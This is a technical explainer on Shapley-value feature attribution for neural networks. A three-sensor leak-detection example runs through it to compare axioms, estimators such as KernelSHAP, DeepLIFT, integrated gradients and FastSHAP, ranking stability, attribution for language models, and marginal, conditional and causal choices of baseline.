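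For the leak case, the Shapley values give g = 0 + 5·z1 + 3·z2 + 0·z3. This sum equals the network's score of 8 when all the readings are present. It does not have to match the network's score when some readings are missing, and with pressure alone it gives 5 instead of the network's 2.

Lundberg and Lee proved that only Shapley values satisfy three properties within this class. Local accuracy requires the sum to equal the output when all the features are present. Missingness requires absent features to have a value of 0. Consistency requires that if the model changes so that a feature's contribution to every coalition stays the same or increases, the feature's value does not fall.

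Derivatives do not have this property. Suppose again that the plant's software caps the leak score at 4. Temperature then adds 2 points when it arrives after pressure and none when it arrives first. In a weaker, uncapped network, where the combined unit has an output weight of 1 instead of 6, temperature adds only 1 point after pressure and still none when it arrives first. Temperature therefore matters more in the capped network, but its derivative at (1, 1, 1) is 0 there and 1 in the weaker network. Its Shapley value is correctly higher in the capped network, at 1 compared with 0.5. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018) made consistency the main practical argument for SHAP, since the only earlier method for attributing individual predictions of tree-based models lacked it.

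The theorem applies only after someone has chosen a value function, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* stresses that this choice affects the attributions. Two programs that use different value functions can both compute exact Shapley values for the same network and still show an operator different bars.

### Fair shares and good explanations

The axioms came from the problem of dividing a payoff, where all the money has to go to someone and a fair rule for distributing it is useful. The points of a leak score don't have to be divided this way, because nobody receives them. An engineer could describe the case completely by saying that pressure contributes 2 points alone, and that pressure and temperature together contribute 6 more. But the efficiency axiom and the format of one number per feature together require the software to divide those 6 points between the two readings, even though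 neither produces them alone.

Averaging over orders also makes more sense in a game than in explaining a recommendation to an operator. *Shapley Value* (The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics, 2017) defines the value as an advance evaluation of a player's prospects. A player who does not know which coalition will form can reasonably care about an average. The operator, however, has a single case in which all the readings are already present, and the network does not receive them in any order. Temperature adds 0 or 6 points depending on the order, so its Shapley value of 3 does not correspond to anything that happens in the plant or the network.

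Kumar and colleagues add that people prefer some contrasts to others in explanations. They cite a beetle species whose wings grow longer at certain temperatures if it has either of two mutations. People prefer temperature as the explanation because it is necessary, while either mutation could replace the other. If long wings are worth 1 point and a beetle has both mutations, the Shapley values are 2/3 for temperature and 1/6 for each mutation. This ranking matches people's preference, so the example is a stronger objection to dividing the credit at all than to the order of the bars.

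Symmetry may be inappropriate when one feature is known to cause another. Kumar and colleagues describe a proposal by Frye and colleagues to average only over orders in which causes come before their effects. If a pressure drop caused the temperature rise, only the order with pressure first would count. With absent readings still at 0, pressure would get 2 and temperature 6, which reverses the ranking. Kumar and colleagues consider the need for prior causal knowledge a significant limitation.

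Additivity is the hardest of the four axioms to justify as a requirement for explanations. Štrumbelj and Kononenko explained what efficiency, symmetry and the null-player axiom mean for a prediction, but not what additivity means. Kumar and colleagues quote Osborne and Rubinstein's game theory textbook, which calls the axiom "mathematically convenient" and "not nearly so innocent as the other two". Without additivity, other divisions are possible, such as giving null features nothing and splitting the total equally among the rest. In the leak case, pressure and temperature would then get 4 each.

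Equal shares look arbitrary for a linear score such as 3·x1 + 5·x2. When both inputs are 1, shares of 3 and 5 are clearly better than 4 and 4. Kumar and colleagues accept this, but they argue that Shapley values are as uninformative as equal shares for some models that are not sums. If a score is the product of two readings and absent readings count as 0, the two always get equal Shapley values. With readings of 2 and 10, each gets 10 of the 20 points. This sensibly reflects that the score needs both readings, since it would be 0 if either were absent. But it is a poor guide to which reading affects the score more when changed, because raising the first by 1 adds 10 points and raising the second by 1 adds only 2.

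Additivity also stops being useful at the threshold. The operator sees a recommendation as well as a score, and the recommendation is not a sum of smaller recommendations. Suppose a coalition is worth 1 when its score reaches 4 and 0 otherwise. Pressure and temperature then get 1/2 each, because neither can trigger the recommendation alone. The two inputs therefore have values of 5 and 3 for the score but equal values for the recommendation. A display should make clear whether it is explaining the score or the recommendation.

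Lundberg and Lee note that Young showed in 1985 that a monotonicity requirement similar to consistency can replace additivity in the proof for the Shapley value. This requirement is easier to defend to an operator than additivity, because a bar is misleading if it shrinks when the network relies on the reading just as much as before. The equal-shares rule has this fault. If the linear score changes from 3·x1 + 5·x2 to x1 + 5·x2, temperature still adds 5 points to every coalition, but its share drops from 4 to 3.

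Shapley values satisfy the axioms but can still pick out the wrong features. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) shows that exact Shapley values can give weight to features that are irrelevant to a prediction and none to features that are relevant. The null-player axiom guarantees a value of 0 only for features that add nothing to any coalition. A feature that adds 4 points in half of the orders and removes 4 in the other half also has a value of 0, although it changes the score in every order.

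Lundberg and Lee also offered evidence that people find the Shapley division natural. They asked online participants to assign credit in two stories. In one, a sickness score was 5 with a fever or a cough alone and 2 with both. In the other, three men answered 5, 4 and 0 questions correctly and together won $5, a dollar for each correct answer by the best scorer. The Shapley values are 1 for each symptom in the first story and $3, $2 and $0 for the men in the second. The participants' answers agreed much more closely with these values than with those of two other attribution methods, LIME and DeepLIFT. But only 30 people responded to one story and 52 to the other, and the second story was about dividing money, which is the problem Shapley's axioms were designed for. The results suggest that people find the values plausible, but participants did not have to use them to make a decision.

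The better defence is that an arbitrary division would be worse. If a screen has room for only one number per reading, someone has to choose a rule for dividing the joint points, and Lundberg and Lee's theorem implies that any other rule of this kind breaks local accuracy, missingness or consistency. This is a good reason to prefer Shapley values to other single-number scores, but not to prefer single numbers to showing the interaction itself. In the leak case, a screen could show 2 points for pressure and 6 for pressure and temperature together, with no averaging. That works with three readings, but thirty readings have more than a billion possible combinations, and no operator could read a list of their joint effects.

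## Calculating Shapley values for a neural network

The leak network has three features and therefore eight coalitions, few enough to work through by hand. Each additional feature doubles the number of coalitions, so d features have 2^d. A display that covers 391 plant parameters would have 2^391, a number with 118 digits, and no computer could run a network that many times. If absent readings take their values from a set of past cases instead of a single baseline, each coalition needs one run per past case.

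Enumerating every coalition becomes infeasible long before 391 features. *Verified SHAP* (Boetius, Bassan and colleagues, 2026) tested the exact routine in the standard SHAP software on small networks, using 100 past cases. The routine took nine seconds on a dataset with 2^20 (about a million) coalitions and ran out of graphics-card memory on anything larger. Most software therefore estimates the values, and an operator needs to know how far the displayed estimates may be from the exact values.

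### Why trees are easier than networks

Some models have a structure that makes enumeration unnecessary. For a linear model with absent features at 0, *Fast Shapley Value Estimation* (2023) gives a feature's Shapley value as its weight times its reading. The calculation is nearly as simple for decision trees. A tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the features, and each end point has its own score. An end point depends only on the features in the tests that lead to it, so a short formula gives each of those features' shares of the score. Additivity then lets the software sum each feature's shares over all the end points and, if the model adds up the scores of many trees, over all the trees.

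Neural networks do not break up this way, because the effect of one input on a ReLU's output depends on the other inputs, and a large network feeds the results of thousands of ReLUs into one another. *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues, 2025) proves that exact calculation is computationally hard for several kinds of network, even with a single fixed baseline.

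Part of Marzouk and colleagues' proof turns a voting problem into a network. Each player has a certain number of votes, a proposal passes if it reaches a quota, and the question is whether a given player can ever change the result. Computer scientists already knew this problem was hard. The network imitates the vote, with one feature for each player. A feature's Shapley value exceeds a certain threshold exactly when its player can change the result, so a fast way to calculate exact Shapley values would also solve the voting problem quickly. Marzouk and colleagues also found that calculating Shapley values for tree models becomes hard when the trees vote on a category instead of adding up their scores.

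Hardness results of this kind mean that no method can be fast in every case, assuming the widely believed conjecture that P ≠ NP, but particular cases may still be solvable, as Vidal and Ferry (2026) point out in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*. Boetius and colleagues' own method takes advantage of this by sorting coalitions into groups and calculating the least and the most that a feature could add within each group. If these limits are the same, the method needs no further runs for that group. In the leak case, temperature adds 6 points to every coalition that contains sensor A and nothing to any other. Each of these two groups carries half the total weight, so temperature's value is exactly 3, and the software doesn't have to consider sensor B separately.

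This method gave exact values for up to 2^25 coalitions, taking about five minutes on the slowest dataset. On a dataset with 60 features, it took 13 seconds to find every value to within 10% of the network's output, but it could not find tight limits on three datasets with fewer features.

Another option is to build a network whose Shapley values are easy to calculate. Each module in *Shapley Explanation Networks* (2021) takes only a few features as input, and *HarsanyiNet* (2023) computes Shapley values in the same pass as its output. An organisation has to choose such a design before training, so neither helps an operator whose plant already has an ordinary network.

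### Sampling orders of arrival

The most direct way to estimate Shapley values is to sample random orderings of the readings. For each ordering, the software starts from the baseline, switches the readings to their actual values one at a time in that order, and runs the network after each switch. It credits each change in the score to the reading just switched, then averages each reading's credits over all the sampled orderings. The estimates are unbiased, meaning they are right on average, although any single estimate can be wrong.

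In the leak case, each order gives temperature either 6 points or 0. With only ten random orders, temperature has about a one-in-six chance of being ranked above pressure, even though the exact values are 3 for temperature and 5 for pressure. With 100 orders, the chance is below one in a thousand. The bars always add up to 8 because the credits in each order do, so an operator can't use the total to check whether the individual bars are accurate.

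The spread of the credits is a better guide. *SHAP@k* (2023) gives the usual 95% confidence interval:

estimate ± 1.96 · σ / √T

Here σ is the standard deviation of the credits and T is the number of sampled orders. For temperature, σ is 3, so 100 orders give an interval of about ±0.6, and halving the interval takes four times as many orders. The expected intervals for pressure and temperature stop overlapping at about 35 orders.

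Following each order with its reverse reduces the error without adding computation per order. In the leak case, a single order and its reverse give exactly 5, 3 and 0, because pressure comes before temperature in only one of the two orders. The result is exact whenever features interact only two at a time. Interactions among three or more features still leave some error.

A large number of features makes each order more expensive, but it does not greatly increase the number of orders needed. *Shapley Context Pruning* (2026), which uses Shapley values to decide what context to give a language model, derives an error limit that holds for all n features at once with probability 1 − δ:

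error ≤ B · √(2 · ln(2n/δ) / M) + 2ε

M is the number of orders, and B is an upper limit on how much any one feature can change the score. The last term applies only if the software uses a learned approximation of the value function, with an error of up to ε. Sampling more orders does not remove this term. For 391 features, about 1,930 orders would bring every estimate to within a tenth of B with 95% probability. That takes some 750,000 runs of the network for one case, which is possible but far too slow for most live displays.

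### KernelSHAP: Shapley values as a regression

KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee also introduced, finds all the values together by fitting a sum. It looks for numbers φ1, …, φd whose total over each coalition comes as close as possible to that coalition's score. The sum must match the network exactly when all the features are present and when none are. Each of the other coalitions has the weight

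π(S) = (d − 1) / [ C(d, |S|) · |S| · (d − |S|) ]

where C(d, |S|) is the number of coalitions of the same size as S. With ten features, a coalition of one or nine features weighs 70 times as much as a coalition of five. Very small and very large coalitions count most because they show what a feature does almost alone and what the score loses without it.

The leak case without sensor B shows that this gives the Shapley values. Pressure alone scores 2 and temperature alone scores 0, with equal weights, and the two values, φ1 for pressure and φ2 for temperature, must add up to 8. The software therefore minimises (2 − φ1)² + (0 − φ2)² subject to φ1 + φ2 = 8, which gives φ1 = 5 and φ2 = 3.

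With many features, KernelSHAP fits the sum to a random sample of coalitions, drawn according to their weights. In *FastSHAP*, Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) describe KernelSHAP as unbiased in experiments, but note that it often needs many samples and must start again for each new case. According to *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* (2026), a sample size that grows as n·log⁴n is enough under certain conditions. For LeverageSHAP, a variant that draws coalitions with different probabilities, the figure is n·log²n. Both grow far more slowly than 2^n, the number of possible coalitions.

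Boetius and colleagues used their exact values to check these estimators on real networks. LeverageSHAP had smaller errors than KernelSHAP, while a third method, TreeMSR, was accurate on some datasets but not on others. A single KernelSHAP run took between one and four seconds at the largest sample sizes that fitted in memory, and was still less accurate than the exact method. A single run also does not show how large its error is. *Approximate Shapley value estimation using sampling without replacement* (2026) addresses this by never drawing the same coalition twice and by resampling the results to estimate how much each value would vary.

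### DeepLIFT and DeepSHAP

KernelSHAP uses only the network's inputs and outputs, whereas DeepLIFT compares every unit's activity for the current case with its activity at the baseline. For each ReLU, DeepLIFT divides the change in output by the change in the input sum to get a multiplier. It then works backwards from the score to the features, multiplying by the weights and the multipliers.

In the leak network, the sum inside the combined unit rises from −1 at the baseline to 1, while the unit's output rises from 0 to 1, so the multiplier is 1/2. With the output weight of 6, pressure and temperature each get 6 × 1/2 = 3 points. The other unit has a multiplier of 1 and adds 2 points for pressure. The result is again 5, 3 and 0, and the calculation took only one run for the baseline, one run for the case and one backward pass.

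DeepSHAP uses the same backward pass to approximate Shapley values, and the usual software averages the results over many baselines. The method treats each unit as a separate problem and combines the solutions as if the units did not affect one another's multipliers. Repeating the calculation with the same baselines always gives the same answer, but that answer can be wrong. Jethani and colleagues warn that such shortcuts are fast but often biased, and using more baselines does not remove that bias.

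### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients, which averages derivatives on the way from the baseline to the case, has this formula for feature i:

IGi = (xi − x′i) · ∫ ∂f/∂xi (x′ + α·(x − x′)) dα, with α running from 0 to 1

All three readings rise together from (0, 0, 0) to (1, 1, 1). The combined unit is inactive for the first half of this path and active for the second. The derivative for pressure is 2 in the first half and 8 in the second, averaging 5. The derivative for temperature is 0 and then 6, averaging 3, and the derivative for sensor B is 0 throughout. Integrated gradients therefore also gives 5, 3 and 0.

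The two methods always agree if the score is a plain sum of separate effects, and they agree here because pressure and temperature play equal parts in the interaction. If the temperature reading is 0.6 instead of 1, the score is 5.6, of which 3.6 points come from the interaction. Shapley values still divide those points equally. Integrated gradients divides them in proportion to how far each reading has risen, so temperature gets less. Capping the score at 4 separates all three methods:

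| Case (points for pressure, temperature) | Shapley | Integrated gradients | DeepLIFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| All readings at 1 | 5, 3 | 5, 3 | 5, 3 |
| Temperature at 0.6 | 3.8, 1.8 | 4.25, 1.35 | 4.25, 1.35 |
| All readings at 1, score capped at 4 | 3, 1 | 2.7, 1.3 | 2.5, 1.5 |

Each pair adds up to the network's score, so the total cannot tell an operator which method produced the bars.

Integrated gradients itself approximates only the integral, which software replaces with an average over finitely many points. With five evenly spaced points ending at α = 1, the leak values are 5.6 and 3.6, which add up to 9.2 instead of 8. With 25 points, the total is 8.24. Unlike the error from sampling orders, this error often shows up in the total, so an engineer can add points until the total is close enough. A common variant, GradientSHAP, uses random baselines and random points along the paths, so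 its results vary between runs. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes it as approximate but quick to compute.

### Trained explainers

All these methods start from scratch for each case. FastSHAP instead trains a second network, the explainer, to return a case's attributions in one pass. Exact values would take too much computation to use as training examples, so Jethani and colleagues use the KernelSHAP regression as the training target. At each step, they pick a case and a random coalition, add up the explainer's attributions for that coalition, and adjust the explainer to bring the sum closer to the coalition's actual score.

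The explainer's attributions may not add up to the score, so FastSHAP divides any gap equally among the features. Suppose an explainer returned 4.7, 2.8 and 0.2 for the leak case. The total is 0.3 too low, so the correction adds 0.1 to each value, giving 4.8, 2.9 and 0.3. Jethani and colleagues prove that this step brings the list as a whole closer to the true values. In this example, however, it raises sensor B's value from 0.2 to 0.3, when the correct value is zero because the network does not use that sensor.

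On four tabular datasets with between 12 and 96 features, sampling methods needed between 200 and 2,000 runs of the model to match the accuracy of FastSHAP's single pass. Accuracy was measured against KernelSHAP runs with very large samples. On images, FastSHAP did better than integrated gradients and Grad-CAM in tests that remove or keep the regions an explanation ranks highest.

Oliveira e Silva and colleagues trained explainers for fraud detection and other risk tasks, where production systems must respond within milliseconds. With absent features set to zero, the explainer's top feature matched KernelSHAP's about 90% of the time, one of the best results among the definitions of absence they compared. The models being explained were logistic regression and boosted trees, not neural networks. Running the explainer again would not reveal the roughly 10% of cases where the top feature differs,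 because a trained explainer repeats the same error every time.

### Fast enough for a live display?

For a network with 391 readings and a single baseline, the methods need roughly the following work for each case:

| Method | Work for one case | Same result every time? |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 random orders | 390,000 runs | No |
| KernelSHAP, 2,000 coalitions | 2,000 runs and a regression | No |
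| Integrated gradients, 50 points | 50 runs forwards and backwards | Yes |
| DeepLIFT | 2 runs and 1 backward pass | Yes |
| FastSHAP | 1 run of the explainer | Yes, once trained |

If one run of the network takes a millisecond, sampling random orders takes six and a half minutes and KernelSHAP takes two seconds, although processing many inputs at once shortens both times. Using 100 past cases instead of one baseline multiplies the work by 100. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026), KernelSHAP with 100 past cases and only ten features took about 24 hours to explain 9,000 loan applicants, or nearly ten seconds each. A ten-second delay is acceptable for an engineer diagnosing a slow fault but too long for a payment system.

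### When to trust the order of the bars

Hwang and colleagues also measured how closely repeated explanations agree when the trained model and the case stay the same. They ran SHAP five times per case, each time with a different sample of 100 past cases. In one example, a model refused a loan with high confidence. The top three features in the first run were the amount of credit, existing credit lines and the length of the loan. None of these were in the second run's top three, which were savings, the checking account and credit history.

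How often the leading feature changes between runs depends on the data. For one type of neural network, the leading feature was the same in about 96% of runs on two small datasets. On a much larger set of credit records, the leading feature differed between two runs in 42.9% of comparisons. The software's budget of 1,024 coalitions covers every combination of that dataset's ten features, so the differences most likely came from the choice of past cases.

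The values themselves had changed very little, so the explanations appeared stable by the usual measure of distance between two lists of attributions. But when several features have nearly equal values, a small change is enough to reorder them. Explanations could be unstable even for predictions made with high confidence. Replacing the past cases with a few typical ones made repeated runs agree much better, but the top three features then often differed from those calculated with all the past cases. Fixing the random seed would have a similar drawback, since it makes the result repeatable but not more accurate.

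Some methods therefore keep sampling until the ranking is reliable. *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings* (2024) presents two methods that test whether the top K features are in the right order and stop when the chance of a mistake is below a chosen level. StableSHAP uses most of its computation to separate closely ranked features near the top. In one example, marital status led by such a wide margin that the first 100 samples were enough. SPRT-SHAP sometimes failed to reach a decision. A near tie is useful to know about, and a display could show the two features as tied instead of forcing an order.

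These tests deal only with sampling error. *The Distributional Uncertainty of the SHAP score in Explainable Machine Learning* (2024) calculates the range of SHAP scores each feature could have when the true distribution of the data is uncertain. In its housing example, one feature was certain to rank first for one case, but the top three could change for four other cases. Retraining also changes the rankings. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) found that the order of 23% of feature pairs was unstable across 50 models trained on the same data with different random seeds. An operator may therefore see a new ranking after a routine software update, even if the plant has not changed.

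### Language models as advisers

A language model that advises an operator takes text as input, so someone has to choose what counts as a feature, such as a word, a sentence or a whole concept. Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025), in *llmSHAP*, asked a model which disease a patient most likely had and treated each symptom in the prompt as a feature. They scored each coalition by sending the model a prompt with only those symptoms and measuring how similar in meaning its answer was to the answer for the full list. A high attribution therefore means that a symptom helped to keep the answer the same, not that it made the diagnosis more likely to be correct.

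Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different answers. This breaks the efficiency axiom. In the leak case, the score for pressure alone appears in the calculations for both readings, with opposite signs, and normally cancels out. Suppose a model with random outputs scored it as 2 when the software calculated the value for pressure, and 2.4 when it calculated the value for temperature. The results would be 5 and 2.8, which add up to 7.8 instead of 8.

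Naudot and colleagues address this by storing the first answer for each coalition and reusing it. This restores the efficiency axiom and, with ten symptoms, reduces the number of calls to the model from about 10,000 to 1,024. It also hides the randomness, and they warn that users may think the system is more predictable than it is. Averaging several answers for each coalition reduces the noise but does not restore the axiom.

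The null-player axiom holds only in a weak sense. Naudot and colleagues show that a feature gets 0 if the measured result is identical with and without it. When answers are random, the results usually differ slightly even if the feature has no influence, so an irrelevant symptom can still get a bar. Storing answers does not prevent this, because the prompts with and without the symptom are different coalitions and have separate answers.

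Even 1,024 calls would take 17 minutes at one second each. A faster method considers only a small window of neighbouring features at a time and leaves the rest in the prompt. With ten features and a window of three, it needs about 64 calls, but it satisfies neither efficiency nor symmetry. For the leak network, a window of two gives pressure 5, temperature 4.5 and sensor B 0, a total of 9.5. In tests with GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, the method's agreement with the full calculation varied less than that of removing one symptom at a time, but more than that of the stored-answer method. Because the full calculation was itself random, it may have caused some of the disagreement.

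*TokenShapley* (2025) avoids sampling by adding a second model that looks up similar passages in a store of text. Exact Shapley values are quick to calculate for this kind of model, so the method can score individual words in the context. But the scores explain the language model's answer only to the extent that the two models behave alike.

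## What it means for an input to be absent

A neural network needs a number for every input, but Shapley values require a score for each coalition of known readings, so the software has to fill in the absent ones. The calculations so far have used 0, the level in the quiet plant. Other choices are equally valid mathematically, and they can change the size and order of the bars and whether an unused sensor gets one.

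Researchers mainly use four value functions. In the formulas, x is the case on the operator's screen, S is the coalition of known readings, X is a randomly chosen past case, and E is an average over past cases.

- Fixed baseline: v(S) = f(x on S, x′ elsewhere). Every absent reading takes its value from one reference case, x′.
- Marginal, or interventional: v(S) = E[f(x on S, X elsewhere)]. The software takes the absent readings from past cases, whether or not they fit the known ones, and averages the scores.
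- Conditional, or observational: v(S) = E[f(X) | X = x on S]. The software averages only over past cases that match the known readings.
- Causal: v(S) = E[f(X) | do(X = x on S)]. The notation do(…) means that someone sets the known readings by force, and the absent ones then respond as they would in the real plant.

### One case, four sets of bars

The table applies two fixed baselines, the marginal version, and the conditional version to the leak case (1, 1, 1). For the last two rows, we assume that in the plant's past cases sensor A and temperature were independently 0 or 1 with equal probability, and that sensor B always equalled A. The middle columns give the score when only the named readings are known.

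| Absent readings | None | A | Temp. | B | A, temp. | Temp., B | Values for A, temp., B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set to 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 5, 3, 0 |
| Set to 0.5 | 1 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 8 | 4 | 4, 3, 0 |
| Marginal | 2.5 | 5 | 4 | 2.5 | 8 | 4 | 3.25, 2.25, 0 |
| Conditional | 2.5 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 8 | 8 | 1.5, 2.5, 1.5 |

A and B together always score the same as A alone, and all three readings together score 8.

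With a baseline of 0.5, sensor A adds 4 points whether it is included before temperature (5 − 1) or after it (8 − 4), and temperature adds 3 either way. The interaction disappears because the combined unit is at its activation threshold at 0.5, so any rise in either reading has its full effect.

In the marginal version, if we know only that A reads 1, temperature could be 0 or 1, so the score is 2 or 8, with an average of 5. If we know only the temperature, the score is 0 or 8, with an average of 4. Sensor A therefore adds 2.5 points if it comes first and 4 if it follows temperature, an average of 3.25. Temperature adds 1.5 points if it comes first and 3 if it follows A, an average of 2.25.

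The conditional version differs only where B is known and A is not. In every past case where B reads 1, A also reads 1, so B alone is worth 5, and B with temperature is worth 8. Whichever pressure sensor is added second contributes nothing. Shapley's formula weights each input's four contributions by 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3, so sensor A gets 2.5/3 + 4/6 + 0 + 0 = 1.5, and B gets the same. Temperature gets 1.5/3 + 3/6 + 3/6 + 3/3 = 2.5. Sensor B, which the network ignores, now has a bar as long as sensor A's, and temperature has moved from second place to first.

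Every row contains exact Shapley values, so the uniqueness proof cannot be used to choose between them. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) argues that this variety makes the uniqueness result meaningless as a reason for preferring any one method. It also corrects Lundberg and Lee's theorem, which needs symmetry as a further condition. Without symmetry, always adding pressure first would also satisfy local accuracy, missingness and consistency, but would give 2, 6 and 0 with the zero baseline.

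### Choosing the reference case

If a fixed baseline stands in for absent inputs, the bars describe a comparison with that baseline. *A Baseline for Shapley Values in MLPs* (Izzo, Lipani and colleagues, 2020) describes zero as the standard choice for neural networks. If the software has standardised the features, zero is also the average of each feature. With a zero baseline, a yes-or-no feature at 0 always gets a bar of 0, as it does when the gradient is multiplied by the input.

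Sundararajan and Najmi suggest choosing a baseline that suits the person who will use the explanation. Someone refused a loan cannot change their age, so a baseline with the same age keeps age out of the explanation and leaves the features they can change. Similarly, a plant operator on a hot day could set the baseline temperature to 1. The baseline case then scores 0, and sensor A gets all 8 points.

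Izzo and colleagues instead use a baseline whose score equals the user's decision threshold. Many combinations of readings give a leak score of exactly 4, so their method narrows the choice by placing every feature at the same percentile of its past values, or at the opposite percentile if the feature lowers the score. If past leak readings were spread evenly from 0 to 1, each baseline reading would be about 0.71. Pressure then gets about 2.3 points and temperature 1.7, which add up to 4, the margin by which the score exceeds the threshold. This baseline suits an operator who wants to know why the recommendation appeared at all.

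The evidence for this baseline is modest. On a sample of credit-card clients, Izzo and colleagues removed the features that each method ranked highest, retrained the network and measured how much its performance fell. Their baseline did best, and the average-case baseline did no better than a random ranking. On artificial data, baselines drawn from past cases did slightly better than theirs. The time needed to find a threshold baseline also grows exponentially with the number of hidden layers.

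Where no single reference case stands out, software can use many. Sundararajan and Najmi describe a version that calculates values for baselines drawn at random from the data and averages them, which is the marginal version in another form. The four equally common past cases in the leak example show what goes into the average:

- Neither reading high: pressure 5, temperature 3
- Only pressure high: pressure 0, temperature 6
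- Only temperature high: pressure 8, temperature 0
- Both high: pressure 0, temperature 0

The averages are 3.25 and 2.25, as in the table. An operator would be mistaken to read them as a comparison with some typical case, since none of the four comparisons gives those numbers.

### The dispute over correlated readings

Marginal and conditional values agree when the features are independent, but readings from the same plant rarely are. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional value function, but KernelSHAP approximates it with the marginal one because conditional averages are hard to estimate.

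Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, treat that approximation as a defect. In their view, v(S) should be the best estimate of the network's score given only the readings in S, and the conditional average minimizes expected squared error. For example, an operator who knows only that sensor B reads 1 should expect a leak score of 5, not 2.5. They warn that ignoring the dependence between features can give very wrong explanations even for a linear model, and they extend KernelSHAP to estimate the conditional averages.

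Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, conclude the opposite, that the marginal approximation was right and the conditional definition was wrong. Their example is a model that outputs x1 and ignores x2, which always equals x1. When both are 1, the conditional version gives each feature 1/4, while the marginal version gives 1/2 to x1 and 0 to x2.

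Their argument depends on distinguishing a quantity in the world from the number someone feeds into the model. The two pressure readings move together in the plant, but an engineer can change the number for B without changing the number for A. The numbers are the only causes of the output, so to find the effect of setting some of them, the engineer should leave the others at their usual values, without adjusting them to fit. This is the marginal calculation, and it requires no knowledge of how pressure and temperature affect each other.

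Conditional values formally satisfy the null-player axiom. The axiom applies to the value function, and sensor B contributes to that function because knowing its reading raises the expected score from 2.5 to 5. Sundararajan and Najmi therefore use a stricter requirement, Dummy, under which a feature that can never change the model's output must get 0. Conditional values fail this requirement, including on real data. A linear model they trained on records of 442 diabetes patients used only three of the ten features, but the other seven still received nonzero conditional attributions.

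They found two further problems with conditional values. The first arises when data are sparse. If each reading in the current case is unique in the records, no other case matches any non-empty coalition, so every such coalition gets the full score. In the leak case, all three readings would then get 5.5/3 = 1.83, however the network uses them. Averaging over nearly matching cases avoids this, but the results then depend on how close a match has to be. The second problem is that raising a feature's value can increase the score but lower the feature's attribution. With a score of 100·x + y and three equally likely cases, (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1), y gets about 16 points when it is 0 and −8 when it is 1. An operator would naturally but wrongly conclude that raising y reduces the score.

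A weakness of the marginal version is that it runs the network on combinations that never occur. Sensors A and B always agree, but half of the runs with A fixed at 1 and B absent have B at 0. This does no harm in the leak network, which ignores B. Suppose, though, that training had also produced a unit that added 10·max(0, x1 − x3) to the score. The unit would always output 0 in practice, so every score in the plant's history would stay the same. The marginal values would still change from 3.25, 2.25 and 0 to 5.75, 2.25 and −2.5, while the conditional values would stay at 1.5, 2.5 and 1.5.

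Whether the new bars are an error depends on what the operator is worried about. If sensor B failed and read 0, the altered network would give a score of 18, so the marginal values reflect a real property of the network. But no past case has tested that property, and a large network may respond to impossible inputs in ways that are irrelevant to its ordinary advice.

### True to the model or true to the data

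Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the marginal and conditional versions are each right for a different purpose. To illustrate being true to the model, they trained a model to predict loan defaults, ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value, and reset the features to their averages in that order. The predicted risk fell much faster with the marginal ranking than with the conditional one.

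"True to the Model or True to the Data?" uses the search for genes that affect a drug response as its example of being true to the data. The paper takes gene measurements from leukaemia patients and simulates a response that depends on 40 of 1,000 genes. The first model was a type that tends to pick one gene from a correlated group and ignore the rest. Conditional Shapley values divided the credit among the correlated genes and recovered more of the 40 than marginal values did. Marginal values worked about as well with a second model, which spread its weights across correlated genes. That model took seconds to train, whereas the conditional calculation took six hours.

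Such experiments cannot settle which version is correct, because the measure of success usually favours one of them. The loan test changes one input at a time and leaves the correlated ones alone, which is the situation marginal values describe. Janzing and colleagues tested both versions on linear models and found smaller errors for the marginal one, but they measured error against weight × (reading − average), which is the marginal value of a linear model. Aas and colleagues treat conditional values as the true ones. The gene experiment is more informative because its standard was a known set of genes, although the responses were simulated.

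Chen and colleagues conclude that marginal values suit most uses of explainable AI, where the aim is to explain the model. That seems right for an operator deciding whether to trust a recommendation. Conditional values can give credit to a sensor the model doesn't use, which could lead someone to recalibrate an instrument that has no effect on the advice. Conditional values are more useful for auditing. In health survey data, Chen and colleagues found that they gave credit to body mass index in a mortality model that did not include it, because it was correlated with features such as waist circumference. A bank could use the same effect to check whether a model that leaves out a sensitive feature still relies on substitutes for it.

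Much of the conflict goes away if the software treats duplicate readings as one player. With A and B combined as "pressure", the marginal and conditional versions both give pressure 3.25 and temperature 2.25, because the two players are now independent. Aas and colleagues also propose grouping dependent features, but they add up the values after calculating them for each feature. Doing this with the conditional values in the table gives pressure 3 and temperature 2.5, which at least puts pressure back above temperature.

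### When one reading causes another

Janzing and colleagues deliberately leave out how features affect one another in the world before the readings reach the model. *Causal Shapley Values* (Heskes, Claassen and colleagues, 2020) accounts for these effects. A feature can affect the output directly, as an input, and indirectly, by changing other features. Marginal values include only the direct effect, so they assign no credit to a root cause that acts entirely through other readings.

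One example is a model that predicts daily bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C. On two days in 2012, one in October and one in December, the temperature was about 13 °C and the model predicted just over 6,000 rentals. Marginal Shapley values gave both days nearly the same explanation, based on temperature. But 13 °C is cool for October and warm for December. Causal Shapley values divided the credit between season and temperature, and gave the two days different explanations.

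For the leak network, the causal values depend on how the sensors are connected. Since B copies A, forcing B to read 1 would not change A, and the causal values are the same as the marginal ones: 3.25, 2.25 and 0. If A copied B instead, forcing B would change A too, and the values would be 1.5, 2.5 and 1.5, with B's share entirely indirect. Both plants would produce identical records, so past data could not be used to determine which set is correct, and an engineer would have to specify which sensor copies the other.

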